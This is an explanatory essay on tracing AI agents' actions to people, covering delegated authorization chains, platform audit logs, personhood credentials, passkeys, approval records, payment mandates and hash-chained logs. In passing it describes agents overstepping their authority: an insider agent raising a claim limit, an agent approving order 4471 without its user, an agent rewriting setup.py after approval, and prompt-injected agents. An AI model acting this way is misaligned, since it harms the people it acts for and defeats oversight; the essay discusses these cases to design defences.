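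Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) found in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* that signing each message doesn't solve this by itself. They built a chain of four parties to handle a made-up medical claim. A client asked a patient's agent for a reimbursement, the patient's agent passed the request to a hospital's agent, and the hospital's agent passed it to an insurer's agent. Each sender signed its own requests. A separate piece of evidence carried the patient's authorisation down the chain, protected by a code that only holders of a shared secret key could compute.

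The researchers tried 15 attacks, including forged senders, altered amounts and replayed requests, and the system rejected 14. In the remaining attack, they added a permission to one link of the chain. The software that checked the chain accepted it because it verified the order of the participants but not whether their permissions had grown from one link to the next. This attack tested only that component, and an outsider without the shared key could not have used the flaw against the full system.

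A dishonest insider was much more successful in a further experiment. The hospital's agent, which legitimately held the shared key, raised the maximum claim from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the code and signed its request as usual. The insurer's agent accepted everything, because the code proved only that a holder of the key, such as the hospital, had produced the authorisation. In a purchasing chain built the same way, an intermediate agent could raise Alice's spending limit and leave a record in which every check had passed.

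Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's signature on the authorisation through every delegation, or using tokens whose holders can reduce the authority granted but never increase it. Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the full set of checks took a median of about five milliseconds on one computer, excluding network delays.

### What deployed platforms record

Large platforms have begun to mark agent activity in their logs. *Audit log events for agents*, from the code-hosting platform GitHub, describes a field called `actor_is_agent` that is always true in entries for an agent's actions. The `user` field holds the person who initiated the event, and `agent_session_id` links to the agent session if the event came from one. GitHub sets these fields itself, so they are better evidence than an authorship label in a commit, which the person submitting the code can edit. But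 GitHub describes them for Copilot, its own assistant. Another company's tool that uses a developer's personal token would probably still appear as the developer.

AWS advises customers to create a separate role for each type of agent, with a name that begins "agent-role-" and a tag that labels it as an agent. It also recommends a rule that stops agents from taking on roles meant for people. To find agent activity in its logs, AWS suggests searching by role name first, because the tags don't appear in every kind of entry. This labeling depends on the customer, so if somebody runs an agent under a human role, it can't be identified by role name or tag.

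AWS also adds its own marks to requests that an agent makes through an MCP server operated by AWS. AWS says the caller cannot spoof these marks because AWS inserts them after the request arrives. It can also log a session identifier and a link to the sign-in where the user authorised the connection, which an investigator can use to trace the request to a person. Customers who run their own MCP server have to program it to add tags and trust that nobody has altered the program. If an assistant runs commands directly instead of using MCP, its requests carry neither the marks nor the tags.

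The database company Snowflake comes closest to inferring that an agent is present, because it goes by how a session was opened. Snowflake's *Agent identity* explains that sessions from the company's own agents are automatically marked as agent sessions. For an outside application, an administrator can switch on a setting that marks every session it opens, or the application can declare an agent during token exchange. An agent that connects with a plain access token goes unmarked. Snowflake would presumably also mislabel a person's session as an agent's if the person typed a query by hand into an application with the setting switched on.

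Snowflake's access log can list a chain of agents, from the one nearest the data to the one at the top. Companies can also use the mark to restrict agents, for instance by hiding a sensitive column whenever an agent is active, even if the user is allowed to see it.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, uses new log fields to record whether its agents acted in "interactive" mode, with a user present who approved the action, or in "autonomous" mode, with no user involved. Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* acknowledges gaps in these records. Actions from the full page of Datadog's chat assistant carry the new fields, but actions from the assistant's small side panel don't yet. The log also can't distinguish agents built by customers or other companies from ordinary use of a key.

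| Platform | What the log can show | Who sets the mark | What goes unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | An agent acted, in which session, and who initiated it | GitHub | Probably other tools that use a person's token |
| AWS, through its own MCP servers | The request came through one of these servers | AWS | Commands sent directly with a developer's key |
| AWS, through agent roles or customers' MCP servers | The agent's role name or tag | The customer | Agents running under a human role |
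| Snowflake | The type of agent, any chain of agents, and the user for delegated work | Snowflake for its own agents; an administrator or application for others | Agents using a plain access token |
| Datadog | The agent, its mode, and the person it acted for | Datadog | Outside agents and some actions of its own |

Anyone searching these logs needs to know which field identifies the user, because systems differ. In a token built to Jones's standard, Alice is the subject and the agent is the actor. Datadog does the reverse, putting the agent's details in the usual user fields and Alice's in new "delegator" fields. A search for Alice in only the usual user fields would return what she did herself and miss everything Datadog's agents did for her. AWS describes an optional design that also makes the agent the subject ("sub") and puts the user in an "onBehalfOf" field.

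Although a platform's mark is good evidence that an agent acted, a missing mark is poor evidence that a person did. In Snowflake's query log, for example, the agent column is blank when no agent ran the query, but it would also be blank if Snowflake failed to recognise the agent.

### An account of its own or a share of Alice's authority

A company can give an agent its own account, like the service accounts that ordinary software uses, or let it act with authority delegated by a user. According to the OpenID Foundation paper, most companies will probably start with service accounts and attach details such as the agent's model and version.

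A separate account suits work that no particular person requested, such as a report that runs every night. The company can give the account fewer permissions than any employee has, and it keeps working when the person who set it up changes jobs. AWS warns against sharing one account among several agents because the log would no longer show which agent acted.

However, a separate account's log doesn't necessarily show who gave the agent its task. The account may also have powers that the requester lacks. For example, an intern who isn't allowed to approve orders could get one approved by asking an agent that is. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. In the system Kumar and colleagues describe, the gateway first checks whether the user is entitled to act through the service account,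 then logs both identities.

Delegation avoids much of this, because the agent can do no more than Alice can, and the record includes her name from the start. But Alice may have far more authority than the task requires. Snowflake lets administrators set stricter limits that apply only while an agent is active. Delegation also assumes the agent works for one person at a time. If Alice and two colleagues with different permissions instruct the same agent in a shared chat channel, it's unclear whose authority the agent should use, and according to the OpenID Foundation paper, no popular protocol supports such an agent.

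Delegation is the better choice for order 4471 because the approval needs the authority of someone who may approve orders. For agents that serve users, AWS recommends combining the two approaches, so that the agent signs in under its own identity and also carries the user's.

Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a survey commissioned by Aembit, a company that sells identity software. Only 36% of organisations gave an agent an identity of its own, while 43% used shared or generic service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. The figures overlap because many organisations do several of these at once. The Cloud Security Alliance's announcement of the survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), reports that 68% could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity.

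### Agents that outlast their authorisation

Alice's agent may keep approving orders after she has logged out or even left the company. In Jones's standard, a token exchange is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling Alice's original token doesn't cancel the agent's unless the company has built its systems to pass the cancellation on.

Some systems are designed to let an agent work while its user is away. AWS can store a token that an agent has obtained for a user from an outside service, and the agent can retrieve it without a new login while it remains valid. This is useful for overnight work, but it also means that a user's name beside an action is not evidence that the user was signed in at the time.

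Short expiry times help, provided nothing renews the token automatically. Some tokens let one agent restrict their permissions and pass them to another agent without contacting the login system. These are harder to cancel because the login system may have no record of who holds them. The OpenID Foundation paper suggests limiting how many times a token can be used as well as how long it lasts. A token good for ten approvals would cap the damage even if the cancellation arrived late.

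Cancelling an agent's token leaves its account in place, so somebody also has to remove the account when the agent is taken out of use. Only 21% of organisations had a formal process for doing so in a survey published by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) and commissioned by Token Security, which sells security software for agents.

### How many organisations can trace an agent to a person

Only 28% of organisations can trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their environments, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). The Alliance discloses that Strata Identity, which sells identity software, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The survey drew 285 responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025, so the figure is more than a year old.

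It isn't entirely clear whether all of the 28% can trace an agent's actions to a person. Strata says they can trace them to "a human sponsor", but a news report, *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*, has "an initiating system or human". If the report's wording is right, the 28% could include companies that can trace an action only to a scheduled job with no person attached, and the share that can trace actions to a person would be lower. Strata has an interest in a low number, but one is plausible because 44% of respondents to the same survey said their organisations authenticated agents with static keys, and 35% said they relied on shared service accounts.

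Even with complete records of this kind, a company could tell only that purchasing-agent-7 submitted the approval of order 4471 using Alice's authority. A field like Datadog's "interactive" mode would also record that she was present and approved it, but not whether the judgement was hers.

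## Establishing that a person was present

A log field that marks a session as "interactive" is only the software's own report that a user was there. Better evidence has to come from the user, for example a fingerprint on a sensor or a passport shown to an official. Such evidence might support any of three claims about order 4471, and they are easy to confuse:

- A real person holds the account that approved it.
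- Someone was at the device at 02:14.
- That person intended to approve order 4471.

Personhood credentials help show that a real person holds an account, and passkeys help show that someone was at a device. Intention is harder to establish, and people tend to infer it from those two facts.

### One credential per person

Proof of personhood is evidence that a real and distinct person is behind an account or request, ideally without revealing which person. Alice's employer doesn't need proof that she exists, because it hired her. A public website usually knows much less about its users, and a thousand new accounts could belong to a thousand customers or to one person running a thousand agents.

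Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a general design for such proof. It relies on two things that they argued AI systems could not do: pass as a person offline and break modern cryptography. One version would work like this:

1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government, a charity or a company. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before.
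2. The person's device creates a pair of linked keys. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials, and the private key stays with the person.
3. When a website asks for proof, the device shows that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, so the website doesn't learn which key it is.
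4. The device also computes a pseudonym from the credential and the website's identity. The website stores the pseudonym and recognises it if the same credential comes back.

Another website would receive a different pseudonym. The two sites could not match the pseudonyms even if they pooled their records with the issuer's, although they might still track the person by other means, such as browser details. Adler and colleagues require this separation and also require each issuer to give a person at most one credential.

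The limit of one credential per person depends on the check at enrolment. A government could accept a tax number and record that it had been used, but not which credential the person received. An issuer could also compare an applicant's fingerprints or irises with those of earlier applicants, or ask existing holders to vouch for newcomers. Vouching can show that someone exists, but a person with two separate groups of friends might collect two credentials.

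*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes two types of credential. Trusted authorities issue personhood credentials, which attest that the holder is unique and can include attributes such as age. People issue relationship credentials to one another, which capture reputation and real-world dealings. Because these are separate, friends can vouch for someone's reputation without having to establish that the person has only one credential. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes the same two types, with companies and universities among the issuers of personhood credentials. Each issuer confirms only that the holder is unique within its own community.

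Adler and colleagues listed goals for a credential system and sketched some tools for building one. Choudhuri and colleagues define the goals formally, including unlinkability between contexts and resistance to one person posing as many, and give efficient cryptographic constructions that meet the definitions.

### Fifty agents on a ticket site

Adler and colleagues suggest that limits per person could reduce ticket scalping. Suppose a site sells at most four tickets to each customer, and a scalper opens 50 accounts and has an AI agent run each one. The site would treat the accounts as 50 customers and could sell the scalper 200 tickets.

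Now suppose the site requires a personhood credential, and Bruno lets all 50 agents use his. The software computes every agent's pseudonym from the same two inputs, Bruno's credential and the site's identity, so all 50 agents present the same pseudonym. The site's log might read:

```
agent-01   person 7f3a91   4 tickets   sold
agent-02   person 7f3a91   4 tickets   refused: limit reached
   ...
agent-50   person 7f3a91   4 tickets   refused: limit reached
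```

An agent can't get around the limit by inventing a new pseudonym, as long as the zero-knowledge proof also shows that the pseudonym came from a valid credential. The site never learns Bruno's name, and it doesn't need to know whether he or an agent clicked "buy". If it bans him, all 50 agents lose access at once. Similarly, an auction site could notice that several bidders were agents of one person.

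The limit is looser if the site accepts more than one issuer. With credentials from three issuers, Bruno would have three pseudonyms and could buy 12 tickets. If he also paid 20 friends to lend him one credential each, he could buy another 80. He could also report a credential lost, and if the issuer quickly replaced it with one that had new keys, he would get a new pseudonym and four more tickets.

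### What a touch or fingerprint shows

Bruno may have enrolled months before the sale, so his credential is poor evidence that he was at a computer when the tickets sold. A passkey gives better evidence. It replaces a password with a pair of keys, and the private key stays in an authenticator, which can be a phone, a laptop or a small USB device. The current rules are in *Web Authentication* (2026), published by W3C, which sets many of the web's technical standards.

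When Alice logs in with a passkey, the purchasing system sends her authenticator a random number called a challenge. The authenticator prompts her for a gesture, such as a touch, and then signs data that includes the challenge and the website's identity. The purchasing system checks the signature against the public key it stored when she registered. Because the challenge is new each time, nobody can reuse an old signature.

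The signed data also includes a set of on/off flags. The user-presence flag means somebody interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it. The user-verification flag means somebody also passed a check meant to tell users apart, such as a PIN or fingerprint. The authenticator performs this check itself, and the website receives only the result.

| Signed evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
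|---|---|---|
| A valid signature on a new challenge | An authenticator holding Alice's passkey answered this request | Whether anyone was there |
| User presence | Somebody touched the authenticator or interacted with it in another way | Who it was |
| User verification | Somebody passed a PIN, password or biometric check | Which person, if several can pass it |
| Backup status | Whether the passkey can be, or has been, copied for use on other devices | Which device answered |

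A fingerprint therefore doesn't identify Alice to the purchasing system. W3C explains that repeated verification shows the same "user" each time, but it counts people who share an authenticator as one user. If Alice's husband has enrolled his fingerprint on her laptop, the purchasing system cannot distinguish his approvals from hers.

The flags are only as reliable as the authenticator that sets them. The standard allows authenticators that are ordinary software on a computer or that keep their keys on a server, and a program could be written to set both flags with nobody there. A company can reduce this risk by requiring attestation at registration, which is signed evidence of what type of authenticator holds the passkey. It also needs to decide whether to make verification compulsory. By default a website requests verification but doesn't require it, so Alice might log in with a touch alone.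 An investigator would need the stored flags to know whether she was also verified.

Most websites ask for the touch only at login. If Alice touches her security key in the evening and her session is still open at 02:14, an agent in her browser could approve order 4471 without another touch. The company could prevent this by requiring a new fingerprint check from Alice for each approval.

Even a fingerprint given at 02:14 might not be tied to the order. The authenticator signs the challenge and the website's identity, but it signs the supplier and price only if the purchasing system was designed to include them. W3C describes the signature as the authenticator's assertion that the user consented to a specific transaction, such as a login or a purchase, and defines consent as including reading and understanding the prompt. However, the authenticator can't detect whether Alice read the prompt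 before touching the sensor.

### World's proof of human

The best-known provider of proof of personhood is World, formerly Worldcoin, which was co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A person looks into a football-sized orb that photographs their irises. They then get a World ID, which they can use on their phone to show websites that they are human.

World was already the largest system of its kind in July 2024, when it announced 6 million sign-ups. In March 2026, World reported nearly 18 million verified people in more than 160 countries, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. That is about one person in 450 worldwide, so a ticket site that accepted only World verification would turn away nearly all its customers.

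Several of the researchers who proposed personhood credentials worked at OpenAI, and an employee of World's developer, Tools for Humanity, contributed to their ideas. The researchers say their paper does not endorse World, and they did not assess whether World ID meets their requirements.

World built its user base partly by offering cryptocurrency to people who had their irises scanned, according to Snow (2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). In April, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that World had still struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up. At the time, World was making its software open source so that any app could use it, and launching a separate World ID app. By the summer it was winding down the token rewards and looking to paid verification for growth, according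 to The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents*.

By October 2026 companies could use World ID in several ways:

- **Video calls.** World announced on 18 October that Zoom and several financial companies, including Bain Capital and VanEck, were adopting its technology. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, explains that verified participants in a Zoom call get a blue badge after their phone's camera checks them against the encrypted record from the orb.
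- **Banking.** Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports a set of tools that combine cryptographic credentials and agent verification with liveness checks, which test whether a camera is seeing a live person.
- **Tickets, dating and documents.** AI News' *World ID Expands Human Verification for AI Agents and Apps* describes Concert Kit, which reserves access to tickets for verified people, as well as uses of World ID by Tinder and Docusign.

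The Zoom badge is meant to show that participants are who they claim to be, which a personhood credential does not. It could help against deepfakes, but someone with a badge could still spend the whole call reading out a model's answers.

#### Proofs that agents can carry

In March 2026, World also launched a trial version of AgentKit, a toolkit that lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an agent. AgentKit works with x402, a system that Coinbase and Cloudflare developed for payments by agents. According to Blockchain News, a website that uses x402 can request proof that a person backs the agent, either in addition to payment or instead of it.

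World expects one person to have several agents. It gives an example, similar to the ticket site, of what can go wrong without verification. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a few people used large groups of agents to promote cryptocurrency tokens, and the platform couldn't distinguish this from independent activity.

World later opened the service to individual users of agents such as Claude Code and Codex. According to Unchained's *World Expands AgentKit as It Bids to Verify the Humans*, the user connects a World ID, generates an API key and links the agent. An API key is a secret that lets one program use another, and software can generally use one repeatedly with nobody present. The agent's proof is therefore evidence that a verified person linked the agent at some point, but not that the person was present when the agent used the proof.

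#### Regulators and the iris scans

Data protection authorities have repeatedly challenged World's collection of biometric data. In March 2024, Spain's authority ordered World to stop collecting personal data there. Adler and colleagues report that by August, authorities in several jurisdictions had investigated World and some of the bans had been lifted. In December 2024, the Bavarian authority ordered World to delete some of the data it had collected.

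World replies that it keeps no central database of individuals and encrypts each record so that the company can't read it. "Everything is open source and auditable," its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune. Publishing the software and the orb's design helps outsiders look for problems, but Adler and colleagues point out that publishing a device's design doesn't fully show that a particular device is free of hidden changes. Anyone using an orb therefore has to trust that it matches the published design.

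Like World, Yoti, which makes a digital ID app, has had trouble in Spain. The Spanish data protection authority fined it €950,000 in a case about biometrics. Rijo (2026), in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*, reports that existing users could keep the app but would get no more updates, and that an appeal could bring it back to app stores. If a website relies on a single provider, its new customers in one country could suddenly have no way to enrol.

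### Objections to personhood credentials

People can sell or lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a website doesn't limit how often a credential can be used. In these farms, people would pass the check and then hand their accounts to AI, much as workers now solve CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out bots) for a fraction of a cent each.

The main reply is that limiting how many credentials each person can hold makes them scarce. Someone with only one has more to lose by selling it, so a buyer who wants hundreds will have to pay more. Issuers can also make credentials expire quickly or check from time to time that the original holder still has them, although this is hard to do without learning more about the holder. These measures should make renting credentials on a large scale more expensive. They do little to stop a holder from lending a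 credential to an agent, because the holder can renew it whenever asked.

Another objection is that credentials would exclude people. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. If issuers relied on passports or national identity cards, many of these people couldn't enrol. Websites could require a credential only for extra features and leave the basic service open to everyone. Personhood credentials might help some people who can't use services that now demand official identification, but only if an issuer accepts other proof, such as vouching or biometrics.

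Biometrics would reach more people, since nearly everyone has fingerprints or irises, but they would also require collecting data that people can't change if it leaks. Adler and colleagues don't require biometrics and suggest offering a choice of issuers that use different methods. That would help someone who has a passport and would prefer not to have an iris scan, but not someone whose only option is the scan.

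Issuers' power is also a concern. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a private issuer could decide which websites may use its system. Issuers also have financial interests. World had a reason to enrol as many people as possible while it was rewarding sign-ups with cryptocurrency, and it will have more reason to please the businesses that pay as it moves to paid verification. Adler and colleagues propose audits, public oversight, and several competing issuers so that no single one controls access.

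But competition between issuers also makes the ticket limit easier to get around, because each extra issuer the site accepts gives Bruno another possible pseudonym and four more tickets. The site could limit this by choosing issuers that serve different groups, such as residents of different states, because few people would qualify for more than one. Adler and colleagues think a small number of credentials per person is an acceptable compromise. For ticket sales it probably is, since Bruno with 12 tickets is much less of a problem than Bruno with 200. An online vote would be a harder case, because even two votes per person could change a close result.

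### Whether the holder chose the action

Unchained describes AgentKit as a way for websites to confirm that an agent is acting on behalf of a verified human. A valid proof doesn't show that the human wanted whatever the agent did, though a website could easily conclude that it does.

Suppose the purchasing system required proof of personhood with every approval, and Alice had let her agent use her credential. Order 4471 would pass the check under all five histories. The agent would present a valid proof whether it was following her standing instruction or had approved the order when she asked only for a summary.

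Requiring a new fingerprint check for each approval would give stronger evidence that Alice was present. If the authenticator is trustworthy and only Alice can unlock it, the check rules out the two histories in which the agent approved the order without her. It doesn't distinguish between the remaining three, in which she decided alone, took a model's advice or clicked without reading. An agent could also fill in the approval and leave Alice to respond to the fingerprint prompt, which she might do out of habit.

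The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops passkey standards, has begun work on standards for agents. One supporter on its board says the hard problem is "binding human intent to agent action" rather than a lack of new cryptographic building blocks.

Websites arguably don't need to know who chose an action if they can hold somebody responsible for it. Adler and colleagues take roughly this view of agents. In one example, an online marketplace lets people send agents to negotiate for them, provided a personhood credential backs each agent. If an agent causes harm and the person who sent it does nothing about it, the marketplace can suspend that person, who can't simply return with another agent. The marketplace can do this without knowing whether the person or the agent chose the harmful action.

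For a ticket site or a marketplace, that may be enough. It is less useful when someone wants compensation, because a person who has lost money to an agent can't sue a pseudonym. It also does little for Alice's employer, which already knows whose account approved order 4471 and can discipline her. The employer needs to find out whether she made the decision, and a personhood credential doesn't show that.

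A missing proof is also hard to interpret. Adler and colleagues suggest that if trustworthy people routinely verify their agents, others may start to distrust agents that lack verification. This argument depends on credentials being easy to get. While most people have none, an unverified agent may belong to someone who has never been near an iris-scanning orb or doesn't want to be scanned.

Some websites might want to forbid agents altogether. A dating site, for example, could promise that members with verified accounts write every message themselves. Adler and colleagues expect such a rule to be hard to enforce, because a member could pass the check in person and then let an agent write the messages. The site would have to look for other signs of an agent, such as activity at all hours of the day.

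## Recording an approval so that it can be examined later

A fingerprint check can show that somebody was at Alice's laptop at 02:14. To find out what that person agreed to, her employer also needs a record of what they were shown, which "alice approved purchase order 4471" doesn't include. The screen may have shown the whole order, or just a total and a green button. Someone may have edited the order since. If a rule Alice set weeks earlier approved the order for her, she may not have seen a screen at all.

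The approval record is the part of an audit trail that covers what the system asked, what the person saw and how they answered. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 had users approve or reject individual operations as of April 2026. However, a product can ask for approval without keeping a copy of what it asked.

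### The fields of an approval record

A fuller record of Alice's approval, again invented, might look like this:

```
action proposed     40 office chairs, Nordholm Supply, EUR 3,200
proposed by         purchasing-agent-7, model release 3.1, instructions v18
shown on screen     supplier and total; item list collapsed
available to open   quote (9 pages), budget, last three orders
opened              none
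displayed           02:13:57 UTC
answered            02:14:01 UTC
answer              yes
edits               none
answer covers       this order only
approval setting    ask for every order above EUR 500
```

The first field holds the order itself, because an order number would lead an investigator only to the current version. A separate field records what the screen showed, because the same order can look different on a phone and a laptop. Here the list of items was collapsed, so Alice approved €3,200 of goods without seeing what they were.

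The agent's instructions matter because a small change in them can change what it proposes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical case of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators would need to know which model version, prompt templates and settings the chatbot was using. In many organisations those details are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

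Alice didn't open the nine-page quote, and the four seconds she took to answer wouldn't have been long enough to read it. An investigator would learn less from a ten-minute gap, since Alice could have spent it reading or doing something else. Edits are more informative than timing. If Alice had cut the order to 30 chairs, the investigator would know she had at least thought about the quantity. Similarly, Ojewale and colleagues say that a hospital investigating missed follow-ups would want to know how often doctors accepted notes drafted by an assistant with minimal edits.

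Approval prompts often include an "always allow" button, and one click can authorise hundreds of later actions. Wang and colleagues found that such clicks steadily widen what an agent may do, with no principled way to narrow it again. A standing rule like this therefore needs its own log entry, with its exact wording, author and expiry date, and every action taken under the rule should refer to that entry. For example, the log could record order 4471 as "approved under rule 12, set by alice on 3 March".

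The last field helps explain missing approvals. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing with three settings for its coding agents. The agent only proposes changes under "assist", leaving the user to apply them, and acts without confirmation under "autopilot". The default, "approve", lets the agent edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but requires it to ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory or submitting a workflow. An investigator who finds an edited project file with no approval needs to know the setting before treating this as suspicious.

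### Approving a command and approving its effects

With an office-chair order, the approver can at least see what will happen. With a coding agent, the prompt may contain only this:

> Run `python3 setup.py`?

The command tells Python to run whatever is in the file setup.py. The name suggests a routine installation, but the file could contain these two lines:

```python
import shutil
shutil.rmtree("reports")
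```

Suppose a command deletes the folder "reports" and everything in it. A developer who clicks "yes" has approved the command and, formally, the deletion, but may not have known that any files were at risk.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, so the only human approval to record was the decision to turn off the prompts.

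A good record would separately list the command shown on the screen, any effects the screen described, and the effects that followed. If the system logged the deletion only afterwards, the developer may not have known about it when clicking "yes". The record should also include the contents of setup.py at the moment of approval, because the agent could rewrite the file after the developer approves the command but before it runs.

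*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, describes a keyboard shortcut that explains a command and its risks to the approver without running the command. The handbook also advises users to ask which files, account or host the command touches and whether they could reverse it. The approval record could store the explanation and whether the user requested it.

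*Shall We Approve?* (2026) goes further and gives the approver a report of the command's observed effects along with the command. If the approver allows the command, the system keeps the resulting changes; otherwise, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer alternative. The report can miss some effects, such as a change that does nothing until the computer next starts, so the approver has instructions not to treat the absence of an observed effect as proof of safety. The approver in this design is another language model, so a log that recorded only "approved" would not show that no person had looked.

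### Signing the displayed action

Alice might deny that she ever saw this version of the order. Her employer would struggle to prove otherwise, because its own staff can edit the database. A digital signature helps by tying her passkey to the exact text.

It relies on a digest, also called a hash, which is a short value that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same digest, and even a tiny change gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest under a modern method such as SHA-256. The purchasing system could use one like this:

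1. It writes the displayed order in a fixed format and computes the digest.
2. It includes the digest in the challenge that it sends to Alice's authenticator.
3. Alice touches the fingerprint sensor, and the authenticator signs the challenge with her private key.
4. The system stores the order text, the challenge and the signature.

An investigator can later recompute the digest from the stored text and check the signature with Alice's public key. If someone has changed €3,200 to €2,300, the new digest won't match the signed one. The system has to keep the text exactly as it was, because an extra space would also cause a mismatch.

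The signature doesn't prove that the text was on the screen. A faulty or malicious program could display an order for €320 and ask the authenticator to sign the digest of one for €3,200. So someone has to vouch for the software that displays the order.

### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025, uses signatures of this kind for shopping by agents. It treats every model involved as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page or in a message hijacks a model.

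AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, distinguishes purchases made with the buyer present from those made under earlier instructions. Both use signed authorisations called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it.

When the buyer is present, a purchase works roughly like this:

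1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the final checkout.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the purchase to the buyer and asks for consent, for instance with a fingerprint. This is a screen that must run on ordinary, predictable code with no language model involved.
3. The trusted surface signs both mandates, which contain the digest of the merchant's signed checkout.
4. The merchant and the payment companies verify the mandates, and signed receipts record the result.

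A buyer who will be away signs "open" mandates that set limits and name the agent's public key. The agent then finds a purchase within those limits and signs the "closed" mandates with its own key. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the buyer allows the agent to buy one pair of gold sneakers from one shop, for at most $200, within an hour. The agent signs a purchase for $199. A merchant that can't tell whether an order meets the limits can refuse it and bring the buyer back to approve the final purchase.

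If Alice's company had bought the chairs this way, the mandates would show, as the two markers do in Ganesan's design, whether the user had signed order 4471 itself or only a set of limits. But Alice may not hold the key that produces the "user" signature. AP2's *Flow Examples* explains that in one of the two trust models, the key belongs to the company that provides the agent, so the signature shows that the provider vouches for Alice's consent. AP2 forbids the provider from letting the agent use the key without the trusted surface, but if Alice's dispute is with the provider, she has to rely on its word that it obeyed.

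The mandates also don't record how the agent interpreted the request. The agent drafts them, and the specification doesn't cover how it works out what the buyer wants. Before an unattended purchase, the agent must repeat its understanding back to the buyer for confirmation. If Alice asks for black chairs but the agent drafts a mandate for blue ones, and she confirms it without noticing, the signed evidence will show that she authorised blue chairs. A hijacked agent could also pick the worst product within her limits and still pass every check.

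In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the digests and checks that the receipts match the mandates. According to the specification, the mandates can then serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw. The specification sets no rules on how long anyone must keep the mandates.

The card industry is working on the same problem. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has asked for feedback on a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let the companies in a card payment access information about what the consumer authorised, which they don't routinely exchange today.

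### Detecting later changes with a hash chain

A signature protects one approval. A system can protect the order of events, and the many entries that nobody signs, by linking each entry to the one before it. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that does this. For each entry, it computes a SHA-256 digest of the contents together with the previous entry's digest. The first entry uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous digest.

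Here is a chain of three entries. The digests are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Contents | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | purchasing-agent-7 proposed order 4471 | GENESIS | 9c41 |
| 2 | rule 12 approved order 4471 | 9c41 | 5be7 |
| 3 | system sent order 4471 to supplier | 5be7 | d208 |

Suppose a manager wants to blame Alice and changes entry 2 to "alice approved order 4471". An auditor who recomputes the digest of entry 2 gets 1f6a, but the stored value is 5be7, so the check fails.

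The manager could also replace the stored digest with 1f6a. Entry 2 then passes, but the check fails at entry 3, which still lists 5be7 as the previous digest. If the manager changes that value to 1f6a and recomputes entry 3's own digest, which becomes 83c0, all three entries pass.

Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can therefore produce a valid chain. If Alice's employer is under investigation and holds the only copy, a successful check is weak evidence. The company can address this by sending the latest digest to an outsider, such as a timestamping service. An outsider who had received d208 on the night of the order would see that the chain now ends in 83c0. The outsider doesn't need the entries, so the company can do this without revealing what it buys. An entry is protected only after the company sends a digest that covers it, so a company that sends one every midnight can still rewrite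 that day's entries until then.

An outside copy also protects the end of the chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying a chain can confirm that nobody has truncated it. But if someone deletes the last entry of a three-entry chain, the first two still form a valid chain, so an auditor can't detect the deletion without knowing that a third entry existed.

A chain cannot show an event that nobody logged. If Alice rejected the order at 02:10 and the software failed to record her refusal, the three entries would still pass every check. An investigator could find the gap only by comparing the chain with another source, such as Alice's laptop or the supplier's records. Rules about which entries must occur together can help find such gaps. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk systems could require an approval entry before any entry that puts a model into service. A similar rule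 for purchasing would flag an order sent without an approval entry, provided the system had logged the order.

### Research designs for audit trails

Ojewale and colleagues designed their trail mainly to cover the life of a model, from its training data to its use. Each approval entry contains the decision's owner, the rationale, what the approval applies to, any conditions and links to supporting documents. People type these in through a command-line tool. That suits a committee deciding whether to release a purchasing agent. But according to Wang and colleagues, one coding task can trigger dozens of prompts, and few people would fill in a rationale for each. The library is a proof of concept, and its developers leave the question of how auditors would use such records to future research.

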